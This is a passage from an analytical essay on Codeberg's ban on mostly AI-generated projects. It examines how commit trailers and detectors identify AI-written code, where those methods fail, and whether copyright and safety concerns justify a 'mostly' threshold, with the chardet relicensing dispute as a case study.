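| Commits | 399 | 370 | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| Pull requests | 399 | 397 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the borderline files were instructions for reviewing code, and most of the borderline commits were small fixes, such as those AI review tools suggest. Another researcher rechecked the eight wrong commits and found evidence of an agent in three.

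These checks did not measure how often the rules miss an agent. The survey counts a commit without traces as human, even if an agent wrote all of it. Searching for only one kind of trace misses more agents. Files alone revealed agents in 12.08% of the projects, a little over half of the survey's lower estimate of 22.20%. Khosravani and Mockus found that searching only for Claude Code's own account misses far more.

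"Confirmed" also means only that an agent was involved. The audit by Rahman and colleagues showed that a person may have written some or all of a pull request credited to an agent. Robbes and colleagues count all of the author's commits in a pull request as AI-assisted if the pull request has a trace of an agent. This is a reasonable way to estimate how common agents are, but it would be unfair to an owner who had written half of those commits by hand.

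Other researchers have tried to identify agents from patterns in their work. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained software to tell apart five agents, including Codex and Claude Code, using 41 features of the commit messages, structure and code of 33,580 pull requests. The software achieved an F1 score of 97.2%, a measure that falls both when it misses an agent's work and when it names the wrong agent. But all the pull requests came from agents, so the score doesn't show how well the software would tell an agent's work from a person's, which is what a moderator would need to know.

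*AgenTag* (2026) also identifies agents by their behaviour. The most useful clue was the length of the pull request's description, followed by how evenly the change was spread across files and then the average length of the commit messages. How agents described and recorded their changes mattered more than what their code looked like. Repository C, a short script that its owner may have uploaded in one commit with the message "first version", has almost no evidence of this kind.

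*AgenTag* also warns that such software can look better than it is if researchers forget to remove the trailers before measuring an agent's messages. The software may then learn to recognise the trailer rather than the agent's writing style, and would be of little use for commits without trailers, where a moderator would most need help. The human examples can be unreliable too. Vaughan (2026), who summarises the research, warns that the account behind a pull request does not reliably show who did the work, because people also submit agents' code under their own names.

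### Why disclosure can backfire

Suppose the owners of all four imaginary repositories keep their tools' default settings. The maintainer of A, the library begun in 2012, uses Claude Code every day, so hundreds of A's commits have a trailer naming Claude. Codex wrote C, the 300-line script, and probably added no trailer. If B's developer also used Codex, the app's commits show no AI use either. D's owner may have copied the prompt tool's code from a chatbot, which leaves no trace in Git. A therefore has the most visible AI use of the four, although it is the only one the clause allows.

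People had reasons to remove trailers long before Codeberg's vote. In *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, some users objected when the tool began listing itself as a co-author. Cursor replied that users could turn this off, since some wanted a record of AI-assisted work and others preferred clean commit messages. One participant wanted to know where code came from when debugging or reviewing it. VelvetShark tells readers that removing the trailers will make their commits "100% yours again", though the AI still did some of the work.

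A ban gives people a stronger reason to hide their AI use. Suppose 1,000 mostly AI-written projects arrive on a forge in one year, and 600 of them have commit trailers that disclose AI use. Moderators who rely on trailers remove those 600 and leave the other 400, whose owners disclosed less. Another 1,000 arrive the next year, but half of the owners who would have included trailers have heard about the removals and leave them out, so the moderators find only 300. People are uploading as many AI-written projects as before, even though visible AI use has halved and the ban appears to be working.

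Forge users who want to avoid AI-written software would also have fewer labels to go by, and maintainers tracing a bug would find it harder to tell which changes an agent had made. Codeberg complains that some people already tell their LLMs to hide their traces. Its informal guidelines give these people no reason to stop, because owners who disclose AI use get no better treatment under them than owners who don't, whereas SourceHut does make that distinction.

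The effect on Codeberg is probably small so far, since nobody has publicly reported a removal. It would grow if moderators began to search for trailers, or if users did so and reported what they found.

### Open Slopware

Volunteers were collecting this kind of evidence months before the vote. *Open Slopware* began as a repository on Codeberg, run by a group called gen-ai-transparency. It lists free software that the group considers "tainted" by AI, usually with alternatives and a link to the evidence. By April 2026 the original was no longer available, but other people were maintaining a fork and said they would contribute their changes back if the original returned.

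The fork's criteria are much broader than Codeberg's clause. Its evidence includes:

- a single commit by Claude in GStreamer, a multimedia framework;
- an AGENTS.md file in the package manager Homebrew;
- a CLAUDE.md entry in the .gitignore file of the audio program FineTune;
- the use of Copilot to review changes to Uptime Kuma, a monitoring tool;
- policies that allow AI-assisted contributions to Mastodon and Lemmy;
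- an apparently AI-generated avatar on the main site of AliasVault, a password manager.

This evidence may be enough for readers who want to avoid any software with a connection to AI, which is the purpose of the list. It is little help in deciding whether a project is "mostly" AI-generated. The avatar isn't code, and a moderator can't use one commit to judge the rest of GStreamer, a large project with decades of history.

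Developers who are open about using AI can also be easier to include in the list than those who use the same tools and keep quiet. The entry for HarfBuzz, a text-rendering library, cites as evidence that a core developer "enthusiastically discloses LLM usage".

The fork's maintainers write that the list is not for harassing developers, and ask readers who object to a project's use of AI to be respectful and constructive. But they cannot control what readers do with the list, and several entries are about individuals. The entry for the media player VLC cites what its lead developer said about vibe coding on his podcast, and the entry for the text editor Vim cites screenshots of an online discussion about its lead maintainer. The list itself uses a disrespectful term, "sloperator", for anyone who generates code or images with AI.

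Some related projects list software whose developers have rejected AI, so they depend on developers' promises. Another publishes a machine-readable list similar to *Open Slopware*. A database of Rust libraries, hosted on Codeberg, works with cargo-deny, which checks the libraries a Rust program uses. If the database included a library by mistake, cargo-deny could reject it in other people's projects before anyone had looked at the evidence.

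## How well software can detect AI-written code

A detector is software that examines code and estimates whether an LLM wrote it. It can be used even when a project's owner has removed every commit trailer and instruction file, because the owner still has to publish the code. Detectors can be very accurate on code that resembles their training examples, but they often fail on other code, and projects on Codeberg vary widely in language, purpose and style.

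### Classifiers that learn from labelled code

A classifier learns to tell AI-written code from human-written code from many labelled examples. For *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) assembled DroidCollection, a dataset of more than a million code samples. They took human-written code from GitHub, programming competitions and research projects. To get comparable AI-written code, they often gave an LLM a human-written program, asked it for instructions that would produce something similar, and then gave those instructions to one of 43 models.

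They used the samples to train DroidDetect, a classifier based on a small language model. During training, the classifier predicts each sample's label, and an algorithm adjusts it to make similar mistakes less likely. It can then score code outside the training samples. The user chooses a threshold and treats code that scores above it as AI-written. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives, but the classifier then misses more AI-written code.

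A classifier will use any pattern that separates the labels, even one that rarely occurs in real projects. In *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) noticed that about 5,000 of 500,000 training samples had a stray line containing only a programming language's name, such as "python". They think LLMs were imitating the formatting of chat replies. A rule that checked for this line improved their results, but a coding agent that edits files directly is unlikely to leave one.

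An LLM may also have written some of the code labeled "human", because Orel and colleagues did not exclude code from the years after coding assistants became popular. To reduce the number of mislabeled samples, they dropped the 7% of "human" samples that an earlier version of their classifier was least certain about.

### Tests of predictability

Other detectors need no labelled examples. An LLM generates code in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A detector can run an LLM over finished code and record how probable each actual token was. *AuthentiGPT* (2023) gives the usual formula for combining these probabilities into one number, called perplexity. For a text of t tokens:

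perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × the sum of log p(token, given all earlier tokens) )

The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. LLMs tend to choose probable tokens, so low perplexity suggests that an LLM wrote the code.

Some tests use each token's rank among the model's candidates instead of its probability, as *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024) describes. Others make small changes to the text and measure how much less probable it becomes, on the theory that an LLM's own output is close to the most probable version. *Between Lines of Code* (2024) adapted this idea to code in a detector called DetectCodeGPT, which makes its changes by inserting spaces and line breaks.

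These tests did poorly on code from recent models. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried six of them on files by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and other LLMs. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks an AI-written example above a human-written one (*DetectLLM*, 2023). Guessing gives 0.5, and the six tests averaged between 0.475 and 0.518. One of them, Fast-DetectGPT, had been the best ready-made detector on DroidCollection a year earlier. The two datasets differ in more than the age of their models, but a moderator in late 2026 would have little reason to rely on perplexity alone.

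Xu and colleagues got better results by comparing two versions of the same small language model. They trained one version on AI-written code and the other on human-written code. For each token, their detector calculates:

score = log p(token, AI version) − log p(token, human version)

A positive score means the token is more typical of AI-written code. Both versions predict routine code well, so it adds little to the total. The average score over a file had an AUROC of 0.838, while the AI version's probabilities alone gave 0.522, barely better than guessing.

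### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an LLM's provider adds to the output. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) distinguishes between methods that add the pattern while the LLM generates code and methods that use another neural network to add it. Programmers can often write the same thing in two ways, such as `a + b` or `b + a` when adding numbers. A provider could use a secret key to choose which form appears in each place, and anyone with the key could later check whether the code matches those choices.

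Longer code has room for a more reliable watermark. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) tested a watermark on solutions to 250 programming problems. GPT-4.1's solutions were longer than Llama 4 Maverick's and had room for an average of 92 bits, compared with 52. The system could therefore repeat each part of the watermark more often in GPT-4.1's solutions and recover it by majority vote if some copies were damaged.

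Checking for a watermark could produce very few false positives. If a person's choices were random, they would match a 32-bit pattern about once in four billion files. But a watermark works only if the provider adds it, and someone who runs an LLM at home can choose one without a watermark. Codeberg could therefore infer almost nothing about who wrote a program from the absence of a watermark. It would also need the key or a checking service to look for one. *Signature vs. Substance* (2025) cites researchers who found that watermarks for text can make the output worse and may not survive later changes.

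### Why code is harder than prose

A Python function that tests whether a number is even will nearly always contain `return n % 2 == 0`, while a paragraph about even numbers can be written in many different ways. The language fixes the symbols and their order, and the task leaves few sensible alternatives. Longer programs allow more choice in their structure, names and comments, so they usually give a detector more evidence.

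Many programmers also run a formatter, which gives everybody's code the same spacing and line breaks. This seems to make detection only slightly harder. When Xu and colleagues removed all formatting from their test files, their detector's AUROC fell by only 0.035. A simple detector that used only spacing reached 0.60.

Comments, which are prose, help the detector more than code does. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human-written files, Xu and colleagues' average-score detector caught 47.1% of the files that contained AI-written code, compared with 22.9% when it used only the comments and 6.4% when it used only the code. Yotkova and colleagues also ended up relying mainly on comments, with the proportion of comment lines and the proportion of verbs in the comments as their two main features. Detectors like these may have trouble with a project that has hardly any comments, or with a person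 who writes unusually thorough ones.

Detectors made for prose often do badly on code, so good results on essays can lead readers to expect too much of them. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven of these detectors and found that they struggled because code differs from prose in grammar and structure. In a test by Orel and colleagues, GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only 53% of the human-written code samples as human. On prose, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) found that the most capable LLMs rarely mistake human writing for AI writing, and that Pangram 4.1, another commercial detector, is rarely wrong when it reports AI.

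### Unfamiliar purposes and languages

DroidDetect is nearly perfect on code that resembles its training data. Its larger version had an F1 score of 0.99 on DroidCollection, where 1 is perfect. Orel and colleagues then trained the smaller version on one kind of code at a time and tested it on the others:

| Training code | General software | Competition solutions | Research code |
|---|---|---|---|
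| General software | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Competition solutions | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Research code | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

Changing the programming language usually lowered scores less. A version trained only on C and C++ scored 0.97 on Java, which has similar syntax, but 0.74 on Python. Still, a detector's published score on one dataset may not hold on another. *CoDet-M4* (2025) reported that its framework effectively separated human-written from LLM-generated code, but on DroidCollection its detector recognised only 38% of the human-written samples.

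*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and harder test, with about two million samples from 77 models in nine languages. For one task, the researchers trained detectors on competition solutions in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on similar code and on code in other languages or for other purposes. The detectors' average macro F1, a score that gives human-written and AI-written code equal weight, fell from 0.63 on familiar code to 0.42 on unfamiliar languages and about 0.20 on code with an unfamiliar purpose.

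All the trained detectors scored lower on the whole test than random guessing would have, at 0.46. A detector can do worse than guessing if it keeps making the same mistake. Several of the simpler detectors scored 0.18, about what a program would get by calling everything AI-written.

Task 13 of SemEval-2026, part of an annual series on language processing, was a public competition on the same task. The organisers' example system scored 0.305. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) describes a detector based on a 27-billion-parameter LLM that scored 0.698, which put it 10th of 81 in an unofficial ranking. Yotkova and colleagues scored 0.674 with a tiny decision tree and a few rules, so the larger model added little.

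Other teams did better. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) reported 0.789. The detector in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) scored 0.993 on familiar code and 0.845 on the test. Chauhan and Nur had trained it to ignore some superficial differences between samples, which seems to have helped.

The worst failures would be especially harmful on a forge, where moderators could act on false flags. *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (G, M and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that scored 0.99 on its training data and 0.35 on unfamiliar code. It still caught 88% of the AI-written samples, but only 22% of its flags were correct.

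Codeberg hosts plenty of code that DroidCollection and AICD Bench do not cover. Neither dataset includes Haskell or Zig, and projects in both languages have moved to Codeberg. Both datasets also exclude samples with non-English documentation, so they do not show how a detector would classify a program with German comments.

LLMs may become better detectors. Orel and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step about a sample of the AICD Bench task, and it scored 0.62 without special training. On prose, LLMs' detection accuracy is closely correlated with their general ability, so current models might do considerably better on code than a 2025 model did.

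### New models and mixed files

A detector can catch code from LLMs it was not trained on. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on code from four LLMs and tested it on four others, including Kimi K2.6. Their published scores imply that, with the threshold set at 1% false positives, one version caught roughly 76% of complete files by the first four models and 84% of those by the other four. The researchers generated both sets of files the same way, by having each model write a program from a description.

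How the code was produced mattered much more. When the researchers ran their detectors on DroidCollection without further training, the best one caught 14.5% of the AI-involved samples at a 1% false positive rate. After training on DroidCollection's own examples, it caught 94%. The researchers conclude that detectors mostly learn how a particular dataset was made, and less about AI-written code in general. Codeberg could not easily fix this with more training, because it would need reliable labels for a large sample of its own projects.

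Mixed files are harder again. For the next test, Xu and colleagues had LLMs complete, refactor or fill gaps in human-written files. The table shows how many of these files one version of their detector caught at 1% false positives:

| AI-written share of the file | Files caught |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 11% |
| 20–40% | 19% |
| 40–60% | 22% |
| 60–80% | 35% |
| 80% or more | 48% |

The detector flags more files as the AI-written share rises, but the detection rate doesn't jump at 50%. It misses most files that are 70% AI-written and flags some that are 10% AI-written. A flag therefore does little to show whether a file is mostly AI-written.

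On another dataset, where half of the AI-written passages were one or two lines long, every method performed close to chance on individual lines. A detector that highlights suspicious lines can look more convincing than it should. On code from before 2022, Xu and colleagues' line detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of whole files as AI-written, but 17% of individual lines.

The best classifier on AICD Bench instead labelled 58% of mixed samples as entirely AI-written and recognised only 39% as mixed. Many of these samples were human-written programs that an LLM had rewritten, so people could also disagree about the right label.

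Editing generally lowers detection, even if the programmer isn't trying to hide AI use, because tidying up an agent's draft changes the names, structure and comments that the detector measures. When Orel and colleagues designed AI-written samples to look human, GPTZero recognised only 10% of them. DroidDetect recognised 92%, but it had trained on similar samples.

### How often a flag would be right

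Suppose Codeberg scanned 10,000 repositories, of which 5% were mostly AI-written. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It sounds accurate, but more than half of its flags would be wrong:

| | 5% are mostly AI-written | 50% are mostly AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly AI-written repositories | 500 | 5,000 |
| Other repositories | 9,500 | 5,000 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 4,500 |
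| Wrong flags | 475 | 250 |
| Proportion of flags that are correct | 49% | 95% |

Both columns use the same detector. In the first, repositories that aren't AI-written outnumber AI-written ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more wrong flags than correct ones. This is a good reason for Codeberg not to scan the whole site, besides the cost it mentioned.

A stricter threshold reduces wrong flags but misses more of the mostly AI-written repositories. If a detector caught 48% of those repositories and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce 240 correct flags and 95 wrong ones in the first column. About 72% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 260 of the 500 mostly AI-written repositories.

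The second column might describe repositories that users had reported, if about half of the reports were justified. But people may report a project because it has long, tidy comments, which may also raise a detector's score. In that case, the report and the score would not be fully independent evidence. If the detector wrongly flagged 30% of the hand-written projects that people report, it would make 1,500 wrong flags instead of 250, and only 75% of its flags would be right.

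### From files to a repository

Most detectors score a file or a short sample, so a moderator would have to combine many scores to judge a repository. Combining scores reduces random errors. Xu and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged about 10% of eight-line blocks in code from before 2022 but fewer than 1% of whole files, partly because a file's score averages many blocks.

The benefit is smaller when the errors have a common cause. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written files, and a moderator suspects any 100-file repository in which it flags more than half the files. If the errors were independent, a hand-written project would almost never come under suspicion. But the files in a repository often share an author, a language and a formatter, so the errors may not be independent.

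Now suppose 4% of programmers have a style that the detector mistakes for an LLM's. It flags 80% of their files and slightly under 2% of everyone else's. On average, it still wrongly flags 5% of files, but it flags almost all of the repositories by that 4%. Among 9,500 hand-written repositories, 380 would be wrongly flagged, not many fewer than the 475 in the earlier example.

According to a formula used by survey statisticians, n files whose errors have a correlation of r provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent files. In the example, r is about 0.49, so 100 files provide about as much information as two independent files. If r were 0.1, they would provide about as much as nine.

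Running several detectors might not protect these programmers either. On AICD Bench, all the models that Orel and colleagues examined wrongly flagged some of the same human-written samples, but no AI-written sample was missed by every model. The wrongly flagged samples fell outside the usual human patterns in the training data but had no obvious signs of AI.

A detector may be able to read only part of a large file at once. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) warns that combining scores from more parts covers more of the code but may dilute the strongest evidence.

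The proportion of flagged files can also overstate the proportion of AI-written code, because Xu and colleagues count a file as AI-involved however little of it an LLM wrote. If an agent added five lines to each of 100 long files, a perfect detector using this definition would flag all 100, even though people wrote nearly all the code in them.

Even if each file had a single author, a moderator would have to correct for the detector's errors. Suppose the detector flags 40% of a project's files. If it catches 90% of AI-written files and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, the true AI-written share is about 41%, because (40 − 5) / (90 − 5) is 0.41. If it catches only 60% of AI-written files in the project's programming language, the share is about 64%. The same result could mean that the project is "mostly" AI-generated or that it isn't, depending on an error rate the moderator probably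 doesn't know.

### What a moderator could do with a score

A high score could justify a closer look at a project that somebody has already reported. For B, the agent-built app, consistently high scores across hundreds of files would be a good reason to read the commit history and ask the developer how they made it. C, the 300-line script, is only one short file, so the score would add very little.

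For A, the library begun in 2012, a moderator could run the detector on versions from before 2022, when hardly any of the code could have come from an LLM. If the detector flags many of those files too, it is probably reacting to the maintainer's style. If it flags few old files and most of the new ones, that is better evidence that an LLM wrote the new code, although a change in the library's purpose or new contributors may also explain the difference. Owners of new projects could offer their older work for the same comparison, unless they are beginners and have none.

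Codeberg could not fairly remove a project based on a detector's score alone. The detector may never have been tested on similar code, and its score does not measure how much of the project an LLM wrote. A low score does not prove that a person wrote the code, because even the better detectors miss many files that are mostly AI-written.

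## Whether copyright and safety concerns support a line at "mostly"

The clause gives two reasons for the ban, unclear copyright status and few safeguards against harmful code. Moderators could use these reasons to decide cases that the wording leaves open, such as an AI draft that a person has rewritten. That works only if the reasons relate to how much of the code an AI wrote.

The copyright reason covers two problems. A project's owner may hold no copyright in its AI-written code, so a licence on that code would bind nobody. The code may also reproduce somebody else's work, which the owner may have had no right to publish.

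### Why an open-source licence needs copyright

Copyright law forbids copying or sharing a program without permission, and a licence gives that permission, often with conditions. Codeberg describes copyright in its documentation as the mechanism behind most software licences. If nobody holds the copyright in a piece of code, anyone can copy it and ignore the licence's conditions.

How much this matters depends on the licence. The GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, requires people who distribute a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. A company could put unprotected code from a GPL project into a closed product without passing on those freedoms. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping a copyright notice and the licence text, so an owner who chose it loses much less.

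Unprotected code is still free to use, study, change and share. Laoutaris reports in *Codeberg* that the association has welcomed public-domain content since late 2025. If so, a lack of copyright alone cannot justify excluding a project. A better complaint is that a GPL notice on unprotected code misleads people about what they may do with it.

AI companies' terms do not solve the problem. The Apache Software Foundation's *Generative tooling terms reviewed*, a draft list with entries from August 2026, summarises several of them. Under the terms for Claude on Google's Vertex AI, customers own all outputs, and Anthropic assigns them any rights it has. But if the law recognises no copyright in the output, Anthropic has none to assign. Amazon's terms for Q Developer also treat the output as the customer's, and the paid version includes an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal claims. Amazon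 makes that promise only to its customer, so someone who downloads the resulting program from Codeberg cannot rely on it.

A participant in *Common legal questions around LLMs?*, a discussion about a possible policy for the Haskell compiler GHC, worried that some providers' terms seem to imply that a user who later breaks them could lose rights in earlier output. That output might already be part of a shared program.

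### German law and the Munich logos

German copyright law protects only "personal intellectual creations", in the translation of § 2 of the Copyright Act (UrhG) by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. A separate provision, § 69a, protects a computer program if it is the result of its author's own intellectual creation, according to the Bundestag bill that introduced the provision. Protection covers every form in which the author expresses the program, including design material, but not the underlying ideas and principles. Neither provision sets a minimum share of human work.

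The mention of design material could help someone who plans a program in detail and leaves the coding to an agent. The person's written plan can have its own copyright, but that copyright would not stop anyone from writing different code based on the same ideas.

On 13 February 2026, the Munich Local Court (AG München) applied the requirement of human authorship to AI output in *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (AG München, 2026). A man had used AI to generate three logos for his website, and an acquaintance copied them onto his own site. The two had already argued about whether copyright could cover AI output, and the court saw signs that the lawsuit was partly motivated by academic interest.

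The man lost on all three logos. He had given the AI only a two-line description of one logo. For another, he had written and tested a 1,700-character prompt, but most of it was general and left the shapes and some of the colours to the AI. The court compared this prompt to a written commission for a human designer. For the third logo, which showed a handshake and a bell, he picked one of four suggestions and then asked for changes, such as more delicate hands. The court considered these requests too technical or too open-ended to express his personality. It gave him no credit for his effort or for paying for a premium version of the tool.

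He could have won if the creative elements in his prompts had dominated the output so strongly that the logo as a whole was his own original creation, but he had to prove this.

The best support for Codeberg's wording in German law is the word "dominate", which is a little like "mostly". But the court was asking whose creative decisions had shaped one particular image. A programmer who types 60% of a program doesn't shape the other 40% by doing so, and one who types none of it could, in principle, give an agent such specific instructions that the code expresses the programmer's own choices.

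That would be hard to prove for code. The court noted that a work is not original if technical considerations or rules left its maker no creative freedom. A function's purpose often dictates most of its code. The ruling is also only a local court's decision about logos, so another German court could treat software differently.

### Thaler and the US Copyright Office

In the best-known American case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture that had no human author because his AI system, the Creativity Machine, had made it on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

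IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) notes that both sides of the debate wanted the Court to clarify the copyright status of works that are substantially AI-generated. The Court did not, so the case gives little guidance on a program that a person designed, prompted and edited.

The Copyright Office had addressed such mixed works in January 2025, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025). It concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output, at least with the technology then generally available. For example, it asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses reading a newspaper. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed or pose, or the human hand that Gemini added to hold the paper. The Office compared repeatedly revising a prompt to re-rolling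 dice, because the user still only accepts or rejects what the AI produces.

The Office left open whether later tools would change this. More precise control could make a user the author, while more automation could weaken the user's claim to authorship. Coding agents allow both, since a programmer can dictate how one function should work or ask for a whole app and let the agent plan it.

Human authors keep the copyright in their own contributions to a mixed work. The Office registered a comic book with AI-generated pictures, but the registration covered only the human-written text and the arrangement of words and pictures. Applicants must disclose AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount of it, and briefly describe what they contributed. Ronacher, who cannot say what percentage of his projects an AI wrote, could probably still describe what he designed. He would have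 more trouble identifying his contribution to code that he and an agent had repeatedly rewritten.

Other countries may grant copyright in AI-generated work more readily. The Office's report describes a 2023 decision in which the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user's copyright in an AI-generated image that he had made with more than 150 prompts and later adjusted. Copyright might therefore protect an AI-written program in one country but not in another.

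### Creative contribution and the share of lines

The American and German approaches both depend on what a person contributed:

| What the person did | U.S. Copyright Office | AG München |
|---|---|---|
| Described the desired result in general terms | No copyright in the output | No copyright in the output |
| Wrote a long prompt or revised it many times | Not enough with the tools of early 2025 | Effort is irrelevant; enough only if the person's creative choices dominate the output |
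| Chose one of several outputs | Not enough alone | Not enough alone |
| Changed the output creatively | Copyright in the changes | Copyright possible if the result reflects the person's personality |
| Gave the AI their own work to adapt | Copyright in the parts still perceptible | Did not arise |

None of these questions can be answered with a percentage. Suppose an agent wrote 40% of a 50,000-line GPL program from instructions such as "add an export button". The clause allows the program, but copyright probably doesn't protect the 20,000 AI-written lines. If so, a company could copy them into a closed-source product as long as it didn't copy the other 30,000.

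In another program of the same size, an agent drafted 80% of the code. The developer wrote the 10,000-line core by hand and creatively restructured much of the agent's work. The clause probably prohibits this program, but the developer still has copyright in the core, and probably in the restructuring too, so anyone who copied the whole program would have to follow the GPL.

An agent's Rust translation of a programmer's own C program is an even clearer example, because by line count it is 100% AI-written. Under § 3 of the UrhG (in juris's English translation), protecting an adaptation does not affect the copyright in the original work. The programmer therefore keeps the rights in any of their original expression that remains in the Rust version.

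### The best defence of "mostly"

According to a Lemmy post, *Codeberg seems to ban vibecoded Projects; reason might be german copyright law*, the word "mostly" ensures enough human input for Codeberg to be reasonably sure that the person sharing the code holds the copyright under German law. That would be a sensible purpose for the vague word, but Codeberg has not given this explanation itself.

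Such a rule would spare moderators from examining every file for creative human work, which would require legal as well as programming expertise. If people wrote more than half of a substantial program, some of their code almost certainly qualifies for copyright and can therefore be licensed.

The rule would rarely let in a program with no copyright-protected code, but it would exclude many that have plenty. If people wrote 45% of a 50,000-line program, they wrote 22,500 lines, more than many entirely hand-written projects contain. Codeberg could make sure that each project had some enforceable copyright with a looser limit than half, excluding only projects that an AI wrote almost entirely. It would need a much stricter limit, excluding nearly all AI-written code, to make sure that the licence covered every line.

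"Unclear copyright status" is also a poor description of some prohibited projects. If an agent built an app from general instructions, the Copyright Office considers the code unprotected, and it is probably unprotected in Germany too. The law is less clear about programs that people and agents wrote together, and the clause allows many of these.

### The chardet dispute

Codeberg's other copyright concern is the "license laundering" of copyleft code. The best-known dispute of this kind is about chardet, a Python module that detects a text's character encoding. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) describes how the dispute began.

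Mark Pilgrim wrote chardet and released version 1.0 in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence. Dan Blanchard later maintained it for many years. The licence kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and Blanchard said in 2021 that he would have changed the licence if he could. In March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, which he had rewritten with Claude, under the MIT licence. It kept the same name and could directly replace earlier versions.

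Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. In a traditional "clean room" rewrite, programmers write the new code without having seen the old code. Blanchard knew the old code well, and Pilgrim argued that "adding a fancy code generator" gave him no additional rights.

Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to produce independent code. He had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on code under the LGPL or GPL. A comparison tool showed almost no similarity between the new version and the old ones. He had designed, reviewed and repeatedly revised the code with Claude, though he had not written it by hand.

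Claude's earlier exposure to chardet complicates this defence. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Claude had read some of the old source at one point, and its training data almost certainly included earlier versions. Blanchard acknowledges this exposure in *chardet rewrite controversy* and provides transcripts for every time Claude accessed the old code. He also reports that the new version is 41 times faster and has about 22 Python files instead of 100, so he did more than reword the original.

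A low similarity score is evidence that 7.0.0 is not a derived work, but it is not proof. Corbet notes that a Lisp translation of chardet would look very different, yet most people would still consider it a derived work. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, however, saw no basis for concluding that 7.0.0 had to use the LGPL. In comments that Willison (2026) quoted on 27 March, he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified any copyrightable expression from the old versions in the new one.

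Corbet expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive and uncertain. The chardet project has not returned to the LGPL. Its changelog first listed version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence and later listed it under 0BSD, which does not even require users to keep a copyright notice.

A permissive licence suits code that may have no copyright. As a reader commented below Corbet's article, the MIT licence is already very close to no copyright. Somebody who used an LLM to write a replacement for a closed program and released it under the GPL would lose more if the code turned out to have no copyright.

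The clause would probably prohibit chardet 7 on Codeberg, since Claude wrote the code. The project's long history before LLMs would count in its favour under the informal guidelines. But neither text helps decide whether Pilgrim is right, because that depends on whether the new code contains parts of the old code that are protected by copyright.

The same is true of code that an LLM reproduces without anyone asking it to. If a 40-line function copies original code from a GPL program, it can infringe copyright whether it is in a 300-line script or in a 100,000-line library, where it makes up 0.04% of the code. The amount of AI-written code is a better guide to this risk than its share of the project. The clause allows a 500,000-line project that is 10% AI-written, which has 50,000 lines that might contain copied code, compared with 300 in Repository C, the script written by Codex.

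A concern about copying is therefore a better reason for a total ban like SourceHut's than for a limit at half. It also fits the Linux kernel's rule, which makes the person who submits AI-written code responsible for its licensing. People can also paste GPL code into their projects without an LLM, so Codeberg would need a way to handle copied code anyway.

### Harmful code

"Harmful code" could mean malicious code, written to steal data or damage a computer, or code with accidental flaws that an attacker can exploit. Codeberg's announcement gives no figures on how often either kind appears in AI-written or hand-written code.

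The safety concern is reasonable. People who type a program have seen every line at least once, whereas a vibe-coded program may contain thousands of lines that nobody has read. LLMs also sometimes recommend software libraries that do not exist. An attacker can register one of the invented names and publish malicious code under it, and a user who trusts the LLM may then install it.

If people wrote more than half of a program, somebody probably understands most of it, so "mostly" has some value as a rule of thumb here too. But attackers need only one flaw, and the clause allows a 50,000-line program with 20,000 AI-written lines that nobody has read. It also prohibits a mostly AI-written 300-line script even if its owner has checked every line.

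Human authorship is not much of a safeguard either. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, exposed passwords and private keys on a large part of the web until its discovery in 2014. One person had written the code and another had reviewed it. In 2024, a developer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years collaborating on the project and earning the maintainer's trust before adding it. XZ Utils was the kind of established project that Codeberg's guidelines favour.

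Even good evidence that AI-written code has more flaws on average would not show that authorship is the right test. Suppose unreviewed AI-written code had three serious flaws per 10,000 lines, unreviewed hand-written code had two, and careful review removed half of them. The clause would still exclude reviewed AI-written code, even though it would have only 1.5 flaws per 10,000 lines, fewer than unreviewed hand-written code.

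### Using the reasons in close cases

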